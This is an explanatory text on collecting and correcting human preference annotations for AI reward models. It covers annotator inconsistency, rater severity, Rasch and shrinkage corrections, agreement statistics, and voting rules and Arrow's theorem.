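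Mood may bias an annotator's labels in a particular direction. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) admitted to choosing "non-hate speech" on days when the whole world seemed too sensitive to them. Another needed a break from such material about every 30 minutes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences the same way at once, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on it.

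### Answers without a settled opinion behind them

All these influences affect annotators more when they have no firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often lack one, drawing on older research in psychology and political science. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported *preference reversals*, in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. The chosen gamble typically offered a good chance of a small prize, and the higher-priced one a small chance of a large prize. People seem to focus more on the money when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. The mismatch between scores and comparisons of AI responses may have a similar cause.

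In 1964, Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions on separate occasions, their answers on several issues were only weakly related, and many looked random. He concluded that the people whose answers looked random had no opinion and had answered anyway. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and results change sharply when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

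Slovic argued in 1995 that many preferences are *constructed*, meaning that people build an opinion from whatever comes to mind when they hear the question rather than recalling a stored one. A treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" therefore attracts more people than one described as having a "10% mortality rate". Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains information, because the person is weighing real considerations. But a different wording may bring different considerations to mind.

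Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, *measurement artefacts* (caused by misreading or confusion about the task) and *genuine preferences* (which may still be unsettled). They propose four tests to tell these apart. An annotator with a genuine preference should answer similarly when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its responses in a different order, and should take a coherent position across related items. None of these tests detects an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "supportive".

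### What the tests found

PRISM, the first data set the researchers examined, contains people's scores from 1 to 100 for chatbot responses. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored responses to two nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. But their appendix shows that only 65 of the 136 involved the same response both times. In the other 71, the responses differed, so different scores may have been reasonable.

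The stricter test used the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one in which a person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and unhelpful the second. Four were artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

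These proportions depend on the researchers' judgement. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so unsurprisingly they classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent answers, so the 44 cases do not show how common each type is overall.

The other data set is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

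Some wording effects cancel out when ratings are averaged. Between two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the mean ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the means were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more annotators would probably not shrink that 15-point gap, though some people may have seen a real difference between the requests.

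### Removing inconsistent annotators

PluriHarms annotators did not rate the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of consistency for their main result. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A value well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme more similarly than prompts in general. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. They also simulated a small annotation project by repeatedly drawing five annotators and recording whether the majority rated each prompt above 50.

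They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures appear to overstate the effect. The 13.2 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. Of the 150 labels, 17 flipped when the researchers used only the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but removing the inconsistent annotators changed only the first 17 labels, or about 11%. Since many prompts were borderline, dropping any half of the annotators would probably have changed some labels.

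The measure also counts varied ratings as inconsistent, even when the prompts differ. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95 counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who rates a worried question differently from a dangerous request does not. Li, Mire and colleagues designed their prompts to vary in severity, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary too. Ratings near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could by itself make strict annotators look more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements lean towards leniency, which may be true, but giving annotators the same prompts more than once would test it better.

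### Whether unstable answers are still useful

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that training needs probabilities, not settled opinions. Someone who would choose response A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn. Averages over many people can also be very stable even when individuals are not. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants judged 30 of the items, and their mean ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals. With slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, split its human preference data into random halves and found correlations of about 0.97 between them.

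Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for constructed preferences that reflect real considerations, but reject it for non-attitudes and for answers that depend on wording or position. The case against non-attitudes is weaker if people without opinions answer at random. Suppose 80% of people with an opinion prefer A, and 30% of answers are coin tosses. A's share falls to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%, so A still wins, but its reward lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The lead shrinks more on prompts where more people lack an opinion, so training will give those prompts too little weight.

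People without opinions cause a more serious problem when they pick the longer or more flattering response than when they choose at random, because their answers then shift the result. High reproducibility doesn't rule this out, since two random halves of the same annotators will share the same preference for longer responses. Probabilities from unstable answers are therefore usable if the developer has varied the order, wording and length, so that the answers average over these influences.

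### Whether filtering removes minority views

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Filtering out the less consistent annotators would therefore not have removed one demographic group, but it would still have removed a point of view, because those annotators were more lenient. Keeping the demographic mix intact is a weak safeguard against that loss. Li, Mire and colleagues found that people with experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, but the traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

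Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority removes minority views by design. Removing those who contradict themselves on repeated items is safer, because people who consistently disagree with the majority will pass. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other. When they rated the similarity of responses on a five-point scale, every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but agreement between annotators was only 0.373, where 1 is perfect. Even a repeat test will penalise people who are torn between two values, so giving their answers less weight seems better than deleting them. Comparing the average ratings before and after filtering will show whether a viewpoint has gone missing.

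### Building checks into the work

Several inexpensive checks help to limit or measure these distortions:

- **Randomise the order of responses.** This turns a position bias into noise. To measure the bias, *SurveyMan* (2014), a tool for debugging surveys, separates answers by the order people saw and tests whether the two sets differ. It uses the Mann-Whitney U test for scores and a chi-squared test for unordered choices.
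- **Repeat some items.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. In their example this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, but at 20 repeats a consistency rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is enough to spot random clicking and too rough for fine distinctions between people.
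- **Reword some items.** Giving each version to a different random group costs no extra judgements. The versions must ask for the same thing, so "accurate" and "accurate and complete" are not a fair pair.
- **Allow "no preference" and "cannot judge".** The second differs from a tie, because it means that the annotator has no basis for an opinion. Annotators should not lose pay for using either.
- **Control for length.** Besides pairing responses of similar length, developers can reverse which is longer in a sample of pairs. They should not aim to remove every link between length and reward, since a fuller answer may be better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections often overshoot, and sets a more sensible target: among answers that are equally correct, length alone should not change the reward.

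Long runs of identical answers are a cheap warning of fatigue, and regular breaks may prevent some of it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators judge the same 20 pairs.

| | Second annotator picks response 1 | Second annotator picks response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks response 1 | 8 | 2 |
| First annotator picks response 2 | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 14 pairs, or 70%. Some of that is luck. The first annotator picks response 1 half the time and the second does so 60% of the time, so by chance they would agree in 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

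κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can mislead when nearly all answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Reporting both raw agreement and kappa is best. *Krippendorff's alpha* is similar and suits larger projects, because it can handle many annotators, missing answers and scales on which a one-step difference matters less than a four-step one.

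Self-agreement is the share of repeated items that a person answers the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This is one reason to use graded comparisons, because the stated strength of a preference helped predict whether it would last.

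### The limit on a reward model's accuracy

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict annotators' choices. Of the five annotators judging A, B and C, three prefer A to B, three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C. A reward model that gives each response one score can at best predict the majority's choice for each pair, which makes it right in 60%, 60% and 100% of cases, an average of 73%. This limit applies even if all five annotators would give the same answers when asked again.

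Inconsistency within one person sets another limit. Let c be the chance that someone gives their usual answer on a particular occasion. Two answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, so the repeat rate is:

r = c² + (1 − c)²

A repeat rate of 68% gives c = 0.8, so even a perfect model of the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could predict their next answer only about 80% of the time. For pairs with a clear preference, the limit is about 85%. The paper's reward model reached 72.8% on such pairs when predicting people it had not learned from. The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard and that people do not remember their first answer. If either assumption fails, the true limit is lower.

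The same formula gives a rough limit on a model's accuracy when r is the agreement between two annotators. *TaP* (2025) describes 60% to 75% agreement as usual for preference data, which implies limits of about 72% to 85%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which implies a limit of at most about 84%, so its reward model's 72% accuracy was probably short of the best possible. A model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate because the model can give the usual answer every time, while either annotator may depart from it.

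A reward model can be highly accurate and still reproduce the annotators' biases. Developers normally test it on judgments from the same kind of annotators, who use the same form. If these annotators also favour longer responses, a reward model that has learned to favour length will score better on the test.

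## Annotators who use the same scale differently

Two annotators can agree about how good a response is and still score it differently, because one considers a 3 a decent score and the other considers it a failing one. These habits, known as *scale use*, affect every score ballot. Giving an annotator the same item again does not reveal them, because a strict annotator can be equally strict each time.

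### Strict, lenient, cautious and extreme

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two kinds of habit. *Severe* annotators give lower scores than other people whatever the quality of the response, and *lenient* ones give higher scores. Annotators also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Some use only the middle of the scale, such as 3 to 5 out of 7, which makes good and bad responses look more alike than they are. Others use mainly the two ends, which exaggerates the differences. Audio researchers often see listeners avoid both ends of the scale, as they tended to in *ODAQ* (2024), a data set of sound-quality ratings on a 100-point scale.

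Differences in how people score can be larger than the differences a developer wants to measure. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who scored recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

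Severity also depended on the question. The stricter reviewer scored delays in the conversation 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer did, but scored its structure only 0.13 lower. The stricter reviewer also flagged critical failures in fewer recordings, 2.0% compared with 5.0%. The two agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, but disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. A developer who collects scores on several criteria therefore needs a separate correction for each criterion.

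### Scores that stretch to fit the batch

People tend to spread their scores over the whole scale even when everything they are judging is good. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this *range-equalising bias* in listening tests. They started with an existing test in which listeners had scored recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers and voice converters, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They then ran four new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources, respectively.

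In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any of the top 11 sources, five of which were natural human speech. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. The average score of the worst source fell by 1.28 points, the largest fall in any of the tests, while a few of the best sources gained slightly. Scores in the new tests were still skewed towards the top of the scale, so listeners kept some absolute sense of quality.

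Narrowing the range also made it easier to tell the best sources apart. The original test found statistically clear differences in only two of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 sources. The narrowest test found 25, with only slightly more ratings per source. A developer who wants to separate several good responses should therefore leave out terrible ones, but should not compare the resulting scores with those from a wider batch.

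Better technology can unintentionally narrow the range of quality in a test. Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi caution that these tests used different listeners and sentences, so the range effect is only one possible explanation.

### Standards that drift

Annotators can also change during a session or between sessions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 of them between the first and second halves of the sequence. A change of standard can look different from a loss of accuracy. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one annotator labelled 5.6% of items from recent papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0%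 in another batch on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a check for drift within sessions would have missed the change.

The drift can be large over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions did not change. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both responses were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared voters with themselves, so stricter newcomers do not explain the increase. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the trend.

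Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. A developer who pools several months of scores or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore mixes different standards, while pairwise choices seem much less affected by this shift.

### A slope and an offset for each annotator

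The simplest model of scale use is a straight line for each annotator:

score = slope × quality + offset + noise

or, for annotator i and response j,

sᵢⱼ = aᵢqⱼ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The offset bᵢ is high for lenient annotators and low for severe ones. The slope aᵢ is small for people who crowd their scores together and large for people who spread them out. The noise eᵢⱼ covers everything else, including unstable answers. The model is only an approximation. The scores of someone who gives only 1s and 5s follow a step rather than a line, and range effects can change a person's slope between batches.

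Suppose the same group of annotators scores both response j and response k. The difference between the two average scores is

average slope × (qⱼ − qₖ) + averaged noise

Each offset appears in both averages, so it cancels. All five annotators in the running example scored A, B and C, so making one of them more lenient would raise all three averages equally. Slopes do not cancel, because an annotator with a slope of 2 moves the averages twice as much as one with a slope of 1. When the two disagree about which response is better, the one who spreads scores more widely has more influence.

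If different people score the two responses, their differences in leniency don't cancel out. Suppose response X is worth 3 and response Y is worth 4. A lenient annotator, who adds 1 to every score, rates only X and gives it 4. A severe annotator, who subtracts 1 from every score, rates only Y and gives it 3. X now looks better, although both annotators would have scored Y higher. If both had scored both responses, the averages would have been 3 for X and 4 for Y.

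Assigning annotators at random turns this error into noise, but the noise can be large. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted offsets to scores in PRISM and found a variance of 115.7 on a 100-point scale, a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. If a separate random annotator scores each response, the offsets alone give the difference between two responses' scores a standard deviation of 10.8 × √2, or about 15 points. With ten separate annotators for each response, it is still about 5 points.

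The error is worse when annotators are not assigned at random. In the study of the interviewing system, the stricter reviewer joined partway through and took about half of each later batch. The raw scores improved by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for differences between the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.102 a month. The original reviewer had scored every batch, and her scores alone showed a similar improvement, 0.124 a month, which makes the adjusted result more credible.

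### Subtracting, standardising and ranking

*Subtracting each annotator's mean* removes the offset if everyone sees responses of similar average quality. Otherwise, it removes real differences in quality. Suppose two annotators are perfectly calibrated, but one scores responses worth 4 and 5 while the other scores responses worth 1 and 2. After subtraction, both have scores of −0.5 and +0.5, so the response worth 4 looks the same as the response worth 1.

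*Standardising* also divides by the spread of the annotator's scores, to remove the slope. It needs more data, because a few scores give a poor estimate of an annotator's usual spread. If an annotator gave only two scores and they differ, they become −1 and +1, whether they were one point apart or four. If an annotator saw several nearly identical responses, standardising magnifies the tiny differences between their scores.

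Conference reviewing has the same problem, since each reviewer reads only a few papers. John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018) cite his experience in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* as a warning against applying simple corrections to small samples.

*Converting scores to ranks* removes every habit that preserves an annotator's order, including curved and uneven ones, but it discards the extra information that scores contain. It also doesn't help with X and Y in the example, because a ranking of one response contains no information.

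All three corrections assume that an annotator's low average reflects a habit of using the scale, not an opinion of the responses. But an annotator may score every response low because all of them were poor by a standard the developer should care about. In PluriHarms, for example, subtracting each annotator's mean would treat the higher harm ratings from people who had experienced online abuse as a quirk of scale use. Developers cannot distinguish habit from opinion using the scores alone, but items whose quality is agreed on can help.

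### Item response models

Psychologists developed *item response models* to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The *many-facet Rasch model* adds the severity of the person marking. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use this form:

log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the annotator's severity and τₖ the extra difficulty of reaching grade k. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring grades. Raising an annotator's severity by 1 therefore divides those odds by about 2.7. Unlike a straight-line model, this model accounts for grades coming in steps and stopping at both ends of the scale.

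Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a version with separate steps for each annotator to OpenAI's summarisation data. Fifteen people had used a seven-point scale to score news summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. Among the language models, T5, which had no training on human feedback, had the highest raw average. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually severe and cautious annotators had scored one of those two models.

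This shows how much the choice of correction can matter, but the new order may not be the true one. The researchers fitted the model to each source separately because they could not reliably estimate a joint version. The separate fits could assign the same annotator a different severity for each source, so some of the change may come from the fitting. Many summaries also had only one annotator.

The same kind of model can compare people with AI judges. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one scale to hate-speech ratings by people and another to ratings by nine language models. The two scales ordered comments similarly (rank correlation 0.916), but the language models had much higher thresholds for the most serious categories, such as calls for violence. Pooling human and AI scores therefore requires more than close agreement on order.

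Most models of this kind treat an annotator's severity as fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets severity change over the sequence of ratings, which could capture drift, but more flexible models require more ratings per person.

### Partial pooling

A developer with few scores from each annotator faces a choice between two poor options. One correction for everybody ignores real differences, and a separate correction for each person partly fits noise. *Partial pooling*, or *shrinkage*, takes a weighted average of the two:

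corrected offset = ω × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the population average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true offsets across people, and V is the uncertainty in one person's estimate. (This τ is unrelated to the grade steps in the Rasch model.) The weight ω is near 1 when people differ a lot and the estimate is precise, and near 0 when the estimate is mostly noise.

Raj applied this method to PRISM, using a reward model's output in place of true quality. The fitted variance of the offsets was 115.7, and the noise had a standard deviation of 23.5. An offset estimated from n scores has an uncertainty of roughly V = 23.5² / n, or 552 / n. The table shows the result for an annotator who appears to be 12 points more lenient than average.

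| Scores from the annotator | V | Weight ω | Estimated leniency after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 27.6 | 0.81 | 9.7 points |
| 144 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 11.6 points |

PRISM annotators gave between 6 and 144 scores each, so the table covers the full range. Each annotator's slope shrinks in the same way, but its uncertainty also depends on how much the reward model's outputs vary among the responses that annotator scored.

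Raj tested the method on 1,394 annotators by fitting it to some of each person's scores and predicting the rest. The typical error (root mean squared error, on the 100-point scale) was 27.13 with no correction and 25.52 with one common slope and offset. Separate fits for each annotator reduced it to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.6% lower than with the common correction. That improvement fell to 5.9% when the test used whole conversations left out of the fit.

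Most of this gain comes from the offsets. Shrinking offsets alone gave a 7.5% improvement, and shrinking slopes alone gave 0.7%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs so that they meant nothing. The method therefore mainly learns each person's usual score, which is useful for prediction but gives little information about which responses are better.

The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of annotators. With about three scores per person, it did worse than the common correction. It needed five per person to do better, while fitting each person separately needed 20 to match the common correction. The method pulls its estimates hardest towards the average for people who give few scores, so if those people come mostly from under-represented groups, it will preserve those groups' scoring habits least.

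The largest failures came from a different test, on HelpSteer2, a data set that scores each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Raj treated these five qualities as five annotators and trained reward models to predict coherence. Shrinkage cut the error by 42% when the reward model was built on Phi-3-medium-14B, but raised it by 171% on Llama-3-8B and 110% on Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing reward models gave unusually similar scores to different responses, which may have left little information for estimating a slope. However, this test used qualities in place of people, and on PRISM the method helped with all three reward models that Raj tried, including one from the Llama family.

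Even when it works, the method cannot improve a reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses an annotator prefers, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive slope and adding the same offset leaves the higher one higher. Accuracy on PRISM pairs was 68.34% with both the common correction and shrinkage. The method does change the size of the gap between rewards, which affects training that uses the rewards' values and not only their order. The limit applies to one annotator at a time, and correcting scores before averaging them across annotators can change the order, as it would for X and Y.

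### Whether scores can beat ranks

Wang and Shah proved that annotators' scores can provide useful information beyond their order, even if an adversary chooses the rising curve that each annotator's scores follow. This counters the strongest argument for using only ranks, which is that nobody knows the true shape of people's scale use. If the curves could take any rising shape, a correction that assumes straight lines may do harm, and only the order seems trustworthy.

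In their basic case, two annotators each score one of two responses, with the assignment made at random. Ranks contain no information here, so a method based on them can only toss a coin. Wang and Shah's rule picks the response with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where d is the gap between the scores and w is any function that rises with d from 0 towards 1, such as d / (1 + d).

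Take X and Y again, with Y truly better. If the lenient annotator gets X, the scores are 4 for X and 3 for Y. The gap is 1, so w is 0.5 and the rule picks Y 25% of the time. If the lenient annotator gets Y, the scores are 2 for X and 5 for Y. The gap is 3, so w is 0.75 and the rule picks Y 87.5% of the time. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 56.25% of the time. Always picking the one with the higher score would be right 50% of the time.

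The proof generalises this. Add up the better response's lead over the two possible assignments. Whatever the curves f₁ and f₂, the total is

[f₁(better) − f₁(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₂(worse)]

Both brackets are positive because both curves rise. If one assignment favours the wrong response, the other must favour the right one by a larger gap, and the rule picks the favoured response more often when the gap is larger.

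The rule must be random, because Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss in this setting. When many annotators each score one of two responses, comparing means, medians or numbers of pairwise wins cannot guarantee better results either. Wang and Shah extended the positive result to rankings of many items in which each person scores one pair, provided every true order is equally likely before any scores are seen.

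The guarantee comes with lower accuracy when annotators are well calibrated. In one simulation with perfect calibration, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss, while choosing the higher score would have made none. With one biased annotator, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss. The theorem also assumes that people's scores match their own rankings. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd tasks for this reason, and much annotation for AI training may be closer to those tasks than to careful peer review.

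The theorem therefore shows that uncalibrated scores can contain more information than an order, but it gives little reason to prefer scores when annotators can compare the responses directly. If both annotators had ranked X and Y, both would have put Y first.

### Making scores comparable from the start

Statistical correction requires annotators to score some of the same responses. If two groups score entirely different responses, no model can separate the effect of strict annotators from that of poor responses. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two people and having at least one person work on all the batches. This overlap must continue over time because an annotator's severity may change within a few months.

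Fixed examples, or *anchors*, also help. Without them, listening-test scores are only relative, according to *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025). In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate one audio system at a time alongside the same poor recording and the same clean one. On a 100-point scale, average scores differed from those of a standard side-by-side test by at most 0.53 points in one experiment and 3.38 in another. The choice of anchor still mattered, as two systems swapped places in the ranking when the researchers replaced the poor recording with a better one.

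Anchors can also correct drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in strictness from votes on other unchanged models, then subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. A developer could do the same by mixing a few old responses into every new batch.

Asking the same questions about every response can link prompts that have no responses in common. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare documents found by a search engine, then answer the same five yes-or-no questions about each document. They used the answers to set a slope and offset for each search's scores. This raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, without changing the order of documents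 within each search.

Annotators' written explanations can also show what they meant by a grade. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to grade how complete an answer was and explain why. GPT-4 then used a fixed set of rules to convert each grade and explanation into a score from 0 to 100. Answers graded as having "minor" omissions averaged 78.6, and those graded as having "major" omissions averaged 50.9. Two answers with the same grade could get different scores if their explanations differed. Workers agreed with each other about as much after the conversion as before.

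## Counting rankings with a voting rule

Ranked ballots avoid the problem of people using rating scales differently, but a developer who has several ballots for the same prompt still has to combine them into one result. Voting theorists have proposed many rules for doing this.

### Four ways to count

*Plurality* counts only first places. In the running example, A has three, B has two and C has none, so A wins.

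*Instant runoff* also starts with first places. If no response has more than half of them, the rule removes the response with the fewest, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one response has a majority. A has three of the five first places, so it wins immediately.

The *Borda count* gives a response one point for every response ranked below it on each ballot. With three responses, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0:

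A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B wins.

The *Copeland rule* compares the responses two at a time by majority and ranks them by how many others they beat. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so A has two wins, B has one and C has none. A response that beats every other one is a *Condorcet winner*, and if there is one, the Copeland rule always selects it.

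B wins under Borda, which favors broadly acceptable options, because all five annotators rank it first or second. A wins under Copeland, which favors options with majority support, because three annotators prefer it to every other option. The other two rank A last, but that doesn't affect the Copeland result.

*Balancing Democracy* (Nitzan and Nitzan) treats this as a conflict between respect for majorities and respect for strength of preference. It compares voting rules by how much each is expected to erode the principle it violates. By that measure, majority rule did better than Borda, and plurality did better than both. The result depends on treating the two kinds of loss as comparable. Borda is also a crude measure of strength of preference. In the example, the two annotators who prefer B to A count double only because they ranked C in between.

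Plurality and instant runoff can miss a response that most people would accept. Suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, two rank C, B, A, and one ranks B, A, C. B beats both A and C by 3 to 2 and has the highest Borda score. But B has only one first place, so instant runoff removes it first and A wins.

### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each response has one win under Copeland and 3 points under Borda, and no rule that treats all annotators and all responses alike can rank one above another.

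Most cycles are less symmetrical. Suppose four annotators rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Copeland still gives a three-way tie, because it ignores the size of each win. The Kemeny and Schulze rules use these sizes to break the cycle.

The *Kemeny rule* chooses, from all possible rankings, the one that contradicts the annotators' pairwise preferences the fewest times. The ranking A, B, C has 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 contradictions and the next best, B, C, A, has 12, so the rule chooses A, B, C. This rule suits the view that disagreement is noise. If there is one true ranking and annotators are equally likely to get any pair wrong, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be the true one.

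The drawback is the number of rankings to consider, about 21 trillion for 16 responses. *Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents* approximates the Kemeny ranking by fitting a rating to each item. The method always gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating, unlike Elo, the rating system used in chess, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model.

The *Schulze method* ranks responses by comparing chains of majority wins. The strength of a chain is the number of annotators behind its narrowest win, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. In the example, A beats B directly with 6 annotators. The only chain from B to A goes through C, with wins of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5 and A ranks above B. A also ranks above C, because the chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, while C beats A with only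 5 annotators. A therefore comes first. A computer can find the strongest chains quickly even when there are many responses.

Kemeny and Schulze both select a Condorcet winner if there is one, so in the running example they put A first, as Copeland does.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An awkward property of Borda is that whether A or B wins can depend on where annotators rank C. In the running example, suppose the two annotators who rank B, C, A move C to last place and now rank B, A, C. Nobody has changed their view of A against B, but the Borda scores are now 8 for A and 7 for B, so A wins instead of B.

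In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn ranked ballots, from a finite group of at least two people, into one collective ranking of at least three options. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties, whatever the ballots are.
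- **Pareto.** If everybody ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everybody else prefers.

Borda meets all of them except independence. According to *Aggregation*, it meets a weaker version, in which the result may also depend on how many options each person places between X and Y. Copeland fails independence too. It ties A with B in the cycle with three annotators. If the third annotator moves C from first place to last, A comes out ahead of B, even though no annotator has changed the order of A and B.

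The theorem matters for training because rewards are numbers, and numbers always form a consistent ranking. So any method that derives rewards from ranked ballots alone, and works for all possible ballots, must break one of the other conditions. Few developers would knowingly ignore a unanimous preference or let one annotator decide everything, so in practice they give up independence. Whether training favours A or B can then depend on which other responses the system happened to produce for the annotators to rank.

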